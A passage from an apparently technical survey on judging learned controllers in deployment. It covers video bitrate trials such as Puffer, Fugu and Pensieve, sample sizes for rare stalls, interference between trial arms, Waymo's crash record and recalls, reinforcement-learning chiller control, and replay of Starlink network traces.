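The spread of the predicted download times matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose the buffer holds 4 seconds and the last chunk had a quality of 17 dB. Another chunk at 17 dB has a 95% chance of taking 1 second to download and a 5% chance of taking 8. A chunk at 15 dB is certain to arrive in time. A planner that uses only the most likely download time predicts no stall and gives the 17 dB chunk 17 points, against 15 - 2 = 13 for the other. A planner that uses both probabilities also subtracts 100 × 0.05 × 4 =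 20 points for the possible 4-second stall, so the 17 dB chunk scores -3 and the planner chooses the safer one. Yan and colleagues had only 39 days of video to test a version of Fugu that used a single best guess, but its stall ratio was five times as high as the full version's.

The main attraction of this division is that engineers can check the learned part. The server records how long each chunk actually took, so every prediction can be compared with the real time within seconds. Pensieve's decisions can't be checked this way because nobody observes what would have happened at a different bitrate. The recorded times also make training on live data practical. Reinforcement learning on live viewers, by contrast, would have to detect small changes in reward despite the noise described above, and Yan and colleagues expected this to be extremely slow without a very broad deployment.

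Predictions that can be checked can still be wrong, though. The errors that matter for severe stalls are rare, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer on an unfamiliar network could trigger a serious failure before anyone retrains the predictor.

### Was the trial fair to Pensieve?

Pensieve was at a disadvantage because it was trained to maximise bitrate, while the trial scored picture quality by SSIM. The other four controllers used the SSIM of every available version of the upcoming chunks to choose among them. The same bitrate can give quite different quality from one chunk to the next, so a controller that maximises bitrate uses some data where it does little to improve the picture. Yan and colleagues could not modify Pensieve to optimise SSIM, and they say a version given SSIM values might do better.

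Pensieve's developers had tested it mostly on a single video, but Puffer needed the less tested version that handles many. Pensieve also learned from older public traces, while Fugu learned from Puffer's own viewers, though a version of Pensieve retrained on Puffer's recordings still did worse than buffer-based control. However, the Puffer team asked Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six models with different settings and deployed the one that did best in manual tests on real networks.

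The SSIM objection explains the picture-quality column, but the original claim still fails because Pensieve came second to buffer-based control on average bitrate. Pensieve's lower stall ratio would not make up for this in the QoE score it was trained on. The difference of 0.02 percentage points is about 0.0004 seconds per chunk, which is worth less than 0.002 points at 4.3 points per second. All of Pensieve's stalling would take only about 0.015 points off a score that starts from an average bitrate of just over 4 Mbps. At the stall rates of a real service, the linear score almost entirely measures bitrate and smoothness, so how often Pensieve changed bitrate could still affect the comparison.

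A later result on the same site is more favourable to reinforcement learning. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, built Gelato, a controller similar to Pensieve, and trained it to maximise SSIM. Its inputs include the size and SSIM of every version of the next five chunks and a longer history of stalls. The researchers ran Gelato on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, during which the controllers they compared played a total of 58.9 years of video. By their own analysis, Gelato stalled 81% less than buffer-based control and 78% less than a version of Fugu that had not been retrained since February 2019, and its picture quality was 0.15 and 0.12 dB higher, respectively.

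These differences are much larger than the noise in the 2019 trial. They show that a network that chooses bitrates directly can beat both a buffer rule and a planner on real viewers, so the earlier result applied only to Pensieve as it stood. The improvement may not be due to SSIM, because Gelato also has a different network, different inputs and training data from Puffer. Gelato did worse than Fugu on variation in quality from chunk to chunk, at 0.77 dB against 0.53 dB.

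The more telling comparison is between two versions of Gelato. One trained on traces drawn at random. The other used a method that sorts traces into groups and draws the rare groups more often. Measured against a third controller, a tuned version of BOLA, the first had 45% fewer stalls and the second 75% fewer. The second version therefore stalled less than half as much as the first, yet their picture quality differed by only 0.01 dB. (For the live test, Patel and colleagues picked the best of four training runs, so a typical run may do less well.)

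### What longer trials add

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's predictor every day and found no benefit. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) re-examined the question using almost 900 days of Puffer data. Over the whole period, the retrained version spent about 4% less time stalled than the version from February 2019. But in some months it stalled half as much as the old version, and in others twice as much, so a one-month trial could have found either a large benefit or a large harm from daily retraining.

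Dietmüller and colleagues also tested their own method, Memento, which keeps unusual samples in the training data instead of selecting samples at random. It ran on Puffer for 292 days and streamed about 10.8 years of video. Video stalled 0.20% of the time, compared with 0.24% with the 2019 predictor, and average picture quality hardly changed. They put the improvement at 14% and report large swings from day to day.

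That is four times as much video per controller as in the 2019 trial, which should make the intervals about half as wide. If so, the difference between the two ratios is uncertain by roughly 9% to 14%. An improvement of 14% is therefore about the smallest detectable with nine months of this traffic, and the exact figure is not very reliable.

### Trials inside large services

A commercial service can collect far more data. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller called ABRL in Facebook's web player for a week, over more than 30 million sessions. Compared with Facebook's existing heuristic, average bitrate rose by 1.6% and stalls fell by 0.4%. On connections below 500 kbps, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The team attributes the modest overall gains mainly to the fact that most people who watch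 in a web browser have good connections.

What ran in the player was not a neural network. The team trained one in simulation, saw that its decisions were close to linear, and replaced it with a formula,

$$\text{target chunk size} = a x + b o + c$$

where $x$ is the predicted bandwidth, $o$ is the buffer level, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The player fetches the largest version below the target. Engineers can read and check such a rule, which was the reason for the change. In simulation, it raised the average stall rate by 0.8% compared with the network. It raised the 95th percentile by 8.9%. So the simplification cost about eleven times as much in the bad cases as on average. The trial is good evidence that reinforcement learning can help find a useful rule, but weaker evidence about how a neural network behaves in service.

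According to Yan and colleagues, the Facebook trial did not detect a change in stalling beyond statistical noise. Mao and colleagues claim 99% confidence for the bitrate gain on every day of the week, but for stalls they claim only that ABRL matched or beat the old controller on average each day.

A rough calculation supports the doubt. If it takes 2 years of video per controller to detect a 15% difference, a 0.4% difference takes $(15/0.4)^2 \approx 1{,}400$ times as much, or about 2,800 years per controller. The 30 million sessions would have to average more than an hour and a half each to provide that much video. The calculation is not conclusive, because Facebook's data may well be less noisy than Puffer's and its stall measure may differ. The safest reading is that ABRL raised bitrate without making stalls noticeably worse, which is a real achievement even if it did not reduce them.

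Newer production trials can measure changes of this size. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) describes a test on 8% of the traffic of a service with 400 million daily users, or roughly 30 million people a day. The test's controller was a heuristic that fetches the highest bitrate whose predicted download time is below a fraction $\beta$ of the buffer. A learned system called LingXi adjusts $\beta$ for each user, based on how likely it predicts that user is to leave after a stall. Like Fugu, this design uses learning for only a narrow part of the task.

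The trial lasted ten days. For the first five, both groups used the same controller, which showed how much they differed to begin with. The team then switched LingXi on for one group and subtracted the earlier difference from the later one. Stall time fell by about 1.3%, with a stated uncertainty of only about 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in a trial this large. Bitrate rose by about 0.1%.

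Stalls were still rare enough to affect the design. On connections above 4,000 kbps, over 95% of users had no stall at all on a given day. LingXi would have made better predictions with eight stalls per person, but collecting them would have taken weeks or months, so the team settled for two. Even a precise average over 30 million people can hide a group that does badly.

*DeLoad* (2025) has an example of that from short-video apps, where the controller decides how much of the upcoming videos to download before the viewer swipes to them. In a seven-day test on live users, a variant that fetched video in fixed 5-second pieces had slightly less stall time on average than the full system, which adapts the size of the pieces. But the full system played much more smoothly for people with low-end devices, who also tend to have poorer connections.

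### When the two groups share a network

Researchers running a trial normally assume that one viewer's controller does not affect another viewer's result. On a congested network this can be false, because viewers in both arms of the trial compete for the same capacity. Statisticians call this interference. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, show that interference can reverse the conclusion of a trial with millions of sessions.

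Let $\mu_T(p)$ be the average outcome for viewers with the new controller when a share $p$ of the traffic uses it, and $\mu_C(p)$ the average for those who still have the old one. A trial measures

$$\tau(p) = \mu_T(p) - \mu_C(p).$$

The operator wants to know what happens if everyone switches, which is the total treatment effect:

$$\text{TTE} = \mu_T(1) - \mu_C(0).$$

The two are equal if nobody's result depends on $p$. One can test this by measuring the spillover, $\mu_C(p) - \mu_C(0)$, the change that the new controller causes for people who do not have it.

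In a laboratory experiment, ten applications shared one link, and each opened either one or two connections. The link divides its capacity equally among connections, so an application with two gets twice as much as an application with one. A trial with any split between the two groups would therefore show a 100% gain in throughput from using two connections. That gain comes entirely from the other group's share, so when all ten applications used two connections, each got the same throughput as when they all used one. The share of data that had to be sent again rose by 200%.

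The Netflix experiment in the same paper was misleading in the opposite direction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix capped its video bitrates to reduce the load on the internet. In an ordinary trial, capped sessions had 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, which suggested that the cap made things worse. Spang and colleagues then used two very similar links that both filled up every evening. For five days, they capped 95% of the traffic on one link and 5% on the other, which gave them about 14 million sessions.

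With the throughput of uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped link set to 100, capped sessions on that link were at about 95. On the mostly capped link, uncapped sessions were at 116 and capped sessions at 112. Capping therefore looked slightly harmful within each link, even though it raised throughput by 12% when capped sessions on the mostly capped link were compared with uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped link. The cap relieved congestion for every session on a link, including the uncapped ones used for comparison, so a comparison within one link could not show the benefit.

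Stalls were again the hardest outcome to estimate. Before the experiment, the first link already had 20% more sessions with stalls than the second, and nobody could identify why. The trials within each link showed a 15% reduction from capping. After adjusting for the earlier difference, Spang and colleagues estimate that the true reduction was between 20% and 30%.

ABR controllers are open to the same problem, because they decide how much data to send. A controller that fetches larger chunks takes capacity from other streams on the same link, so it may look better in a small trial than it would if everyone had it, and a cautious one may look worse. This probably had little effect on Puffer's results, because sixty streams at about 4 Mbps use less than 3% of its server's 10 Gbps connection and the viewers were spread across the United States. But Puffer therefore tests a controller as a tiny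 part of the traffic, and the controller may perform differently when a large service gives it to everyone. The risk of bias is greater in trials like those at Facebook and in *Towards User-level QoE*, where people in both groups may often share a busy link. Spang and colleagues list several published trials of ABR controllers and say they do not know how much interference affected the results.

Spang and colleagues recommend a switchback design for such cases. The operator picks one network, divides the trial into periods, typically of a day, and randomly assigns nearly all the traffic in each period to either the new controller or the old one. When they emulated this design with data from the two Netflix links, the results agreed with those of the full experiment. A simple before-and-after comparison did less well because weekends differ from weekdays.

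The switchback has two drawbacks when severe stalls are the concern. It exposes almost everyone on the chosen network to a controller that may be dangerous. It also produces very little data. Everyone watching on the same day shares the same congestion, so the analysis counts each day as a single observation, and a month of testing gives only about 30, even if millions of people watched.

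## Service records from cars and industrial plant

A streaming service can test a new controller on randomly chosen viewers because the worst result is a frozen picture, but operators rarely run such trials when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment. Instead, they judge the controller mainly on its service record, comparing what happened while it ran with an estimate of what would have happened without it.

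Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest public record of this kind. Its cars contain learned parts, such as object-recognition networks, but Waymo does not state in its safety data or recall filings whether it used reinforcement learning to train any of the driving software. Its record therefore helps show how to judge a deployed system, but is not evidence for or against reinforcement learning. The cooling controller at the end of this section did use reinforcement learning, but its public record is much smaller.

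### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had on surface streets with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

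| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts. The calculation treats the human rate as known, which has little effect on the intervals because that rate is based on billions of miles.

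The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo's benchmark uses police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

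Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which is the right unit for a fleet that usually has only one car in a collision. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as counting crashed vehicles would.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they cover, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers overall and 90% lower than those for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates rise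 late at night.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain a reduction of about 80%. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on three crashes. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the severity as unknown if it has not obtained the report. Two additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

In a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. In Waymo's current data, which cover almost five times that distance, the benefit varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, while front-to-rear injury crashes are 48% below it and make up 88 of the 183 injury crashes.

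### Floods and closed lanes

While this record was improving, Waymo filed several recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it can change their software or restrict where they drive without involving customers.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city 16 days earlier.

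The car had detected the hazard, so the fault lay in its response. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall on 6 May.

The recall for construction zones involved more events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational changes in place. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

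Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the new incidents came after corrective action for those in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone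 incidents*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo then issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents from the recall documents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no final remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways.

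Similarly, Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had updated software by then. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

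### How a low average and a repeated failure fit together

At the time of the freeway ban, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported from its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. The two facts are compatible because an average rate weights each situation by how often it occurs:

$$r = \sum_i q_i\, r_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of miles driven in situation $i$ and $r_i$ is the rate of injury crashes per mile in it. If $q_i$ is tiny, $r_i$ can be enormous without changing $r$ much.

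Suppose Waymo's cars met a flooded fast road once every million miles, drove into the water every time, and injured someone one time in 20. Over 271.3 million miles, that would add about 14 injury crashes to Waymo's 183, raising the rate from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles. Although the cars would be failing in every flood, the reduction in injury crashes relative to the human benchmark would shrink by only one percentage point, to 81%.

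The real events could not have affected the published comparison. San Antonio is outside the five areas it covers, and the construction zones were on freeways, which it excludes. Most of the events also caused no crash, and a car that drives through a work zone at speed but happens to hit nobody adds to the recorded miles without adding to the crash count.

Dividing the failures by the number of times a car met a closed lane would be more informative, but the recall filings do not include that number. Eleven failures in 20,000 encounters would mean the software nearly always handles closed lanes, while 11 in 50 would mean it often fails. Operators can estimate the number of encounters from their driving logs and road-closure notices, although the logs will miss some closures that the software failed to recognise.

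The failures also came in groups, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. All the cars run much the same software, so a closure that one car can't handle can also stop the next. Like repeated freezes on one poor connection, these failures are not independent. A human driver's mistake at a closure usually has little effect on what the driver behind does there.

Shared software also has a safety benefit, because an operator that finds a fault in one car can restrict the whole fleet at once, as Waymo did on the day of the San Antonio flood. But this depends on someone noticing the failure, and people are more likely to notice a car in a creek than one that drove through a closed lane without incident.

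### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Even without these complications, deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, argued that test driving alone could not show within a practical time how driverless cars' fatality rates compare with those of human drivers.

The rule of three applies to miles as well as sessions. Human drivers in the US average roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower.

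Waymo has not quite reached that distance. Even if none of its 271.3 million miles had involved a death, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the assumed human rate. A proper comparison would use vehicles in fatal crashes on the same streets, which would change the result somewhat. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and it includes deaths in its serious-injury category.

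A record with no deaths becomes less likely as the miles accumulate, so a realistic test must allow for some. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the car's true, lower rate. The distance needed is then roughly

$$M = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\lambda_0} + 0.84\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

for a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the car has 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the test needs about 14 billion miles. If it has 80% fewer, about 640 million are enough.

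The argument is therefore strongest against a car that is only slightly safer than human drivers. If Waymo reduces deaths by as much as it appears to reduce injuries, its fleet's record could plausibly show this within a few years. But that evidence would come only after the public had been exposed to the risk, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to put the first cars on the road.

Simulation can provide some evidence before a system has driven hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This method covers only situations in which people have crashed, so it misses those that human drivers handle safely but the software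 might not, such as a flooded road where a driver would turn back.

### What an update does to earlier miles

The calculation assumes that the same driver covered all the miles, but Waymo's total combines many software versions, and an update can change how the car behaves in the situations that matter. The construction-zone update, for example, changed how the software ranks closed lanes against other freeway hazards. Miles driven before that update are still good evidence about ordinary cruising, but weaker evidence about how the car will choose between cones and a slow truck.

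One extreme response is to count only the miles driven since the latest update. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles on each version without a death. By the rule of three, that would exclude only fatality rates above 15 per 100 million miles, which is 15 times the assumed human rate. Each update would reset the count, so no version would get near 300 million miles.

Common outcomes are easier to check. At the human benchmark rates, 20 million miles would produce about 75 injury crashes and four serious ones. Waymo's usual rate would produce about 13 injury crashes over that distance, so a version as bad as the average human driver would stand out clearly. For serious injuries, 20 million miles would be barely enough to rule out a rate as high as the human one, and only if no such crash occurred.

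The other extreme is to combine the records of all software versions, as Waymo mostly does. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too little in each part, that most of the miles are recent anyway, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to estimate how much a technology has reduced crashes so far, but it does not establish that the next version is safe, and Waymo does not claim it does. The company decides whether to release a version using separate tests and a written safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable), and uses the crash record as a later check.

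An operator could also give earlier miles partial weight, according to how much the update changed. To choose the weight, the operator would have to judge which behaviour stayed the same, and could not do that from the crash record. The freeway recalls suggest caution, because cars with the June update had been back on freeways for about three months before the first of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall. If the old software had failed in one of every 1,000 encounters with a closed lane, Waymo would have needed about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the new software was better. Three months without an incident would be weak evidence of improvement unless they included about that many encounters.

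### Cooling two buildings

Large buildings often have a plant of several chillers that cool water for air conditioning. Engineers can try to reduce the plant's energy use by changing its setpoints, the target values, such as water temperature, that the ordinary controllers maintain. The task suits reinforcement learning because it has a clear objective and the effects of a decision develop over time. It also has hard limits, since the plant must keep people comfortable without damaging its own equipment.

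Luo and colleagues (2022), mostly from DeepMind and Google, tested a learned controller at two working sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first as a university campus and the second as a mixed-use commercial building.

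The team's work grew out of a better-known case, the cooling of Google's data centres. The survey does not count that case as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than a predictive planner, such as model predictive control (MPC). It does count the two building trials, but as field experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

The learned controller only recommended setpoints, which the existing controllers carried out. At each decision, it ruled out actions it classed as unsafe. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but it occasionally tried others where its predictions were uncertain. If no safe action remained, it returned control to the plant's existing rules, known as the Sequence of Operations.

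Luo and colleagues name evaluation as one of the main difficulties. A saving is the difference between the energy a plant used and the energy it would have used under its old rules, in the same weather and with the same number of people inside. Engineers can't measure the second quantity because a plant runs under only one controller at a time, so they have to estimate it from other days.

The sample-size formula for comparing training runs gives a rough estimate of how many days this takes. If daily energy use still varies with a standard deviation of 20% after adjusting for weather, detecting a 9% saving would take about 77 days under each controller. If a better adjustment cut the standard deviation to 10%, it would take about 19 days. Hot spells last several days, so neighbouring days are not independent and the real numbers would be higher, but a one-season trial could still measure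 a saving of this size.

The same trial would provide far less evidence about rare damage. By the rule of three, ninety days without an equipment fault would rule out only fault rates above about one a month, and no plant manager would accept a fault every month or two. Extra wear could take years to appear. The two trials are therefore reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning can save energy in a real plant, but much weaker evidence about how often it would cause a serious fault.

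Because the learned controller sometimes hands back control, the savings come from the controller, its safety checks and the old rules together. If most handovers happened on the hottest days, the old rules would have handled the most demanding conditions, and a clean record would be little evidence of how well the learned controller copes with them. Waymo's restrictions have a similar effect, because cars that stay away from floods and freeways cannot collect evidence about driving there. To interpret either record, an operator needs to know how often and under what conditions the system was not used, as well as how it performed when it was.

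## Replaying recorded network conditions

In the cooling trials, engineers had to estimate how much energy the old rules would have used, because each day's weather happens only once. Network conditions are easier to repeat, because an engineer can record how fast a connection carried data in each second and replay the recording to test different controllers. Most published comparisons of video controllers rely on this method. It makes bad sessions much easier to study than a live trial does, but a recording can misrepresent the conditions a different controller would have experienced on the same connection.

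### How a replay works

A trace-driven simulator needs only the trace, the chunk sizes and the buffer equations. Suppose a trace records 8 Mbps in its first second and 2 Mbps in each later second, and the buffer holds 2 seconds of video. The controller receives its measurements and picks a 12-megabit version of the next chunk. The simulator steps through the trace until it has delivered 12 megabits, 8 in the first second and 2 in each of the next two. The download takes 3 seconds, so the viewer waits for 1 second. The simulator updates the buffer, computes the score and starts the next download 3 seconds into the trace.

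A controller that instead picks a 6-megabit version finishes downloading it in 0.75 seconds and starts its next chunk while the link is still fast. Both controllers use the same link, but after one decision they are downloading different chunks at different times.

An emulator runs the real software. A browser plays video from a real server, while a program such as Mahimahi delays the traffic between them and limits it to the recorded rate. Emulation therefore includes effects that a simple simulator leaves out, such as the time a connection takes to reach full speed. But it is slow, because a ten-minute video takes ten minutes to play. The simulator in *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) runs on a graphics processor and completes 8,192 sessions in about half a second.

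Replay's main advantage over a live trial is that every controller meets identical conditions. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of two controllers on the same trace, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho).$$

In a live trial, the two scores come from different viewers, so $\rho$ is about 0. If traces that are hard for one controller are usually hard for the other and $\rho$ is 0.9, the variance of the difference between their scores falls to a tenth, and so does the number of sessions needed. He and Liu's average over 8,192 sessions varies by 0.026 points between random seeds, but they can look for differences of 0.01 because both controllers play the same sessions with the same random delays.

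Pairing controllers on the same traces helps much less with rare failures. If one controller never stalls and the other stalls on 1% of traces, pairing adds no information about that 1%, so the engineer still needs more traces.

An engineer can also choose which conditions to replay. Most of Puffer's data came from viewers who rarely had trouble, but a replay can use only slow connections. *SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of recordings from the Starlink satellite network by average speed, speed in the slowest 5% of measurements, variation in speed, latency, and how often the terminal changes satellite. Testing each group separately shows under which conditions a controller fails. To estimate a failure rate for the whole service, the engineer must weight each group by its share of real sessions.

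### A higher average with much longer stalls

Replayed Starlink traces show unusually clearly how a good average can hide bad sessions. Starlink satellites move quickly across the sky, so terminals keep switching between them, and the connection speed can drop suddenly. *SafeSABR* (Xie et al., preprint, May 2026) tested eight controllers on 79 traces held out from training. The traces date from 2024 and come from Chicago, a site in Germany, and Victoria in Canada. Each session streamed a 192-second video, split into 48 chunks and available at six bitrates from 3 to 120 Mbps.

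| Controller | Average score | Mean stall (s) | Mean stall in the worst 5% (s) | Sessions with over 10 s of stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLA | 4,109 | 1.4 | 14.1 | 2.5% |
| Robust MPC | 4,568 | 1.7 | 16.3 | 3.8% |
| SafeSABR | 4,631 | 2.5 | 22.7 | 7.2% |
| Pensieve | 4,645 | 20.5 | 134.4 | 35.0% |
| Lumos-MPC | 4,660 | 8.1 | 63.8 | 22.8% |
| StarNet-MPC | 4,685 | 5.9 | 40.4 | 21.5% |
| SABR | 4,715 | 7.8 | 54.3 | 22.8% |
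| Comyco | 4,732 | 7.4 | 39.7 | 25.3% |

Lumos-MPC and StarNet-MPC are planners that use learned forecasts of network speed. Comyco learns by imitating an expert, and SABR adds reinforcement learning after imitation. SafeSABR extends SABR with a training penalty for tail stalls and a runtime guard.

Pensieve's average score was 1.7% higher than robust MPC's. But in Pensieve's worst 5% of sessions, the 192-second video froze for an average of 134 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for robust MPC. More than a third of Pensieve's sessions froze for over 10 seconds in total.

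The score subtracts 40 points per second of stall, so stalls lowered Pensieve's score by about 820 points per session and robust MPC's by about 70. Without that penalty, Pensieve scores 5,465 for picture quality and smoothness, and robust MPC scores 4,638. Pensieve's longer stalls therefore cancelled about 750 of the roughly 827 points it gained over robust MPC in picture quality and smoothness.

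A session that fetched every chunk at the top bitrate would score 48 × 120 = 5,760 points before any deduction for stalls. Pensieve averaged 5,465, and the next version down is 60 Mbps, so it must have fetched at least about 90% of its chunks at 120 Mbps. It seems to have learned little beyond requesting the top bitrate nearly every time, which scores well on average if most of the links are fast.

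The ranking by average score also depends heavily on the stall penalty. If the penalty had been 45 points per second instead of 40, robust MPC would have been ahead on the same sessions, 4,559 to 4,542. The severe-stall rates would still have been 3.8% and 35%.

SafeSABR has far fewer severe stalls than the controllers with higher average scores. Xie and colleagues emphasise the comparison with SABR, in which SafeSABR scores 1.8% lower but reduces the severe-stall rate from 22.8% to 7.2%. However, SafeSABR scores only 1.4% higher than robust MPC, a hand-written planner, and has nearly twice its severe-stall rate, so an operator worried about the worst sessions could reasonably keep robust MPC.

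### How much 79 traces can show

Each figure for the worst 5% comes from only four sessions per run. If the traces are independent, the 95% interval is about 1% to 11% for a severe-stall rate of 3.8%, and about 25% to 47% for a rate of 35%. Pensieve's much higher rate is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between SafeSABR and robust MPC could be.

Xie and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not state how many runs they averaged. They may have averaged three runs on the same 79 traces, since the reported 7.2% is not a whole number of sessions out of 79 but matches 17 out of 237. Extra runs can average out differences between trained neural networks, but they add no new network conditions.

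Xie and colleagues also tested their own method against rivals they had trained or set up themselves. Their Pensieve, which nearly always picks the top bitrate, may have been trained badly for these links. They justify one setting of the runtime guard by its low severe-stall rate in a table whose figures match the final test results, so they may have chosen it using the test data. That choice probably made little difference, since the two alternatives had rates of 7.6% and 8.0%.

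*SafeLink-Agent*, a later preprint by an overlapping team, reports a similar gap on Starlink traces. Before any correction, 2.6% of robust MPC's sessions were severe, compared with an average of 39% for the learned controllers. The repeated result makes a fluke less likely, but it isn't an independent check.

### Results by region and satellite handovers

The overall rates also depend on how many traces come from each place. SafeSABR's severe-stall rate was 12.0% on the 36 American traces, 5.8% on the 23 from Victoria and zero on the 20 from Germany. All the high-scoring controllers performed worst on the American traces. In the worst 5% of sessions on those traces, playback stalled for an average of 29.5 seconds with SafeSABR, 43.5 with Comyco, 48.1 with StarNet-MPC and 64.7 with SABR.

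SafeSABR's worst-5% figures were 15.7 seconds for Victoria and 2.1 seconds for Germany. The worst 5% is only two sessions in the United States, two in Victoria and one in Germany. Observing no severe stalls on 20 traces rules out only severe-stall rates above about 14%.

To test the effect of switching satellites, Xie and colleagues counted the handovers in the first 300 seconds of each trace and set apart the 24 traces with the most handovers, the top 30% in each region.

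| Controller | Severe-stall rate, other traces | Severe-stall rate, frequent handovers |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSABR | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| SABR | 17.6% | 34.7% |
| StarNet-MPC | 14.5% | 37.5% |

On the traces with frequent handovers, Comyco's rate was 33.3% and Pensieve's was 48.6%. SafeSABR kept its advantage with a rate of 12.5%, although that is only three of 24 sessions.

It is less certain that handovers caused the extra stalls. The selected traces averaged 17.2 handovers in five minutes, and the others averaged 14.6. Counts this close produce many ties, which Xie and colleagues broke by looking for large drops in speed from one second to the next. The test may therefore have partly selected unstable links, whether or not handovers made them unstable.

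### Averages and tails on three network tasks

*NetRL* (Peng, Xie et al., 2026) reports an average and a measure of bad outcomes for video streaming, load balancing and congestion control. It adapts a language model with about 4 billion parameters to choose network actions. It trains the model separately for each task, first to imitate an existing controller and then with reinforcement learning. All tests are simulations, and the video test replays 100 broadband traces.

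| Task | Controller | Average result | Bad outcomes |
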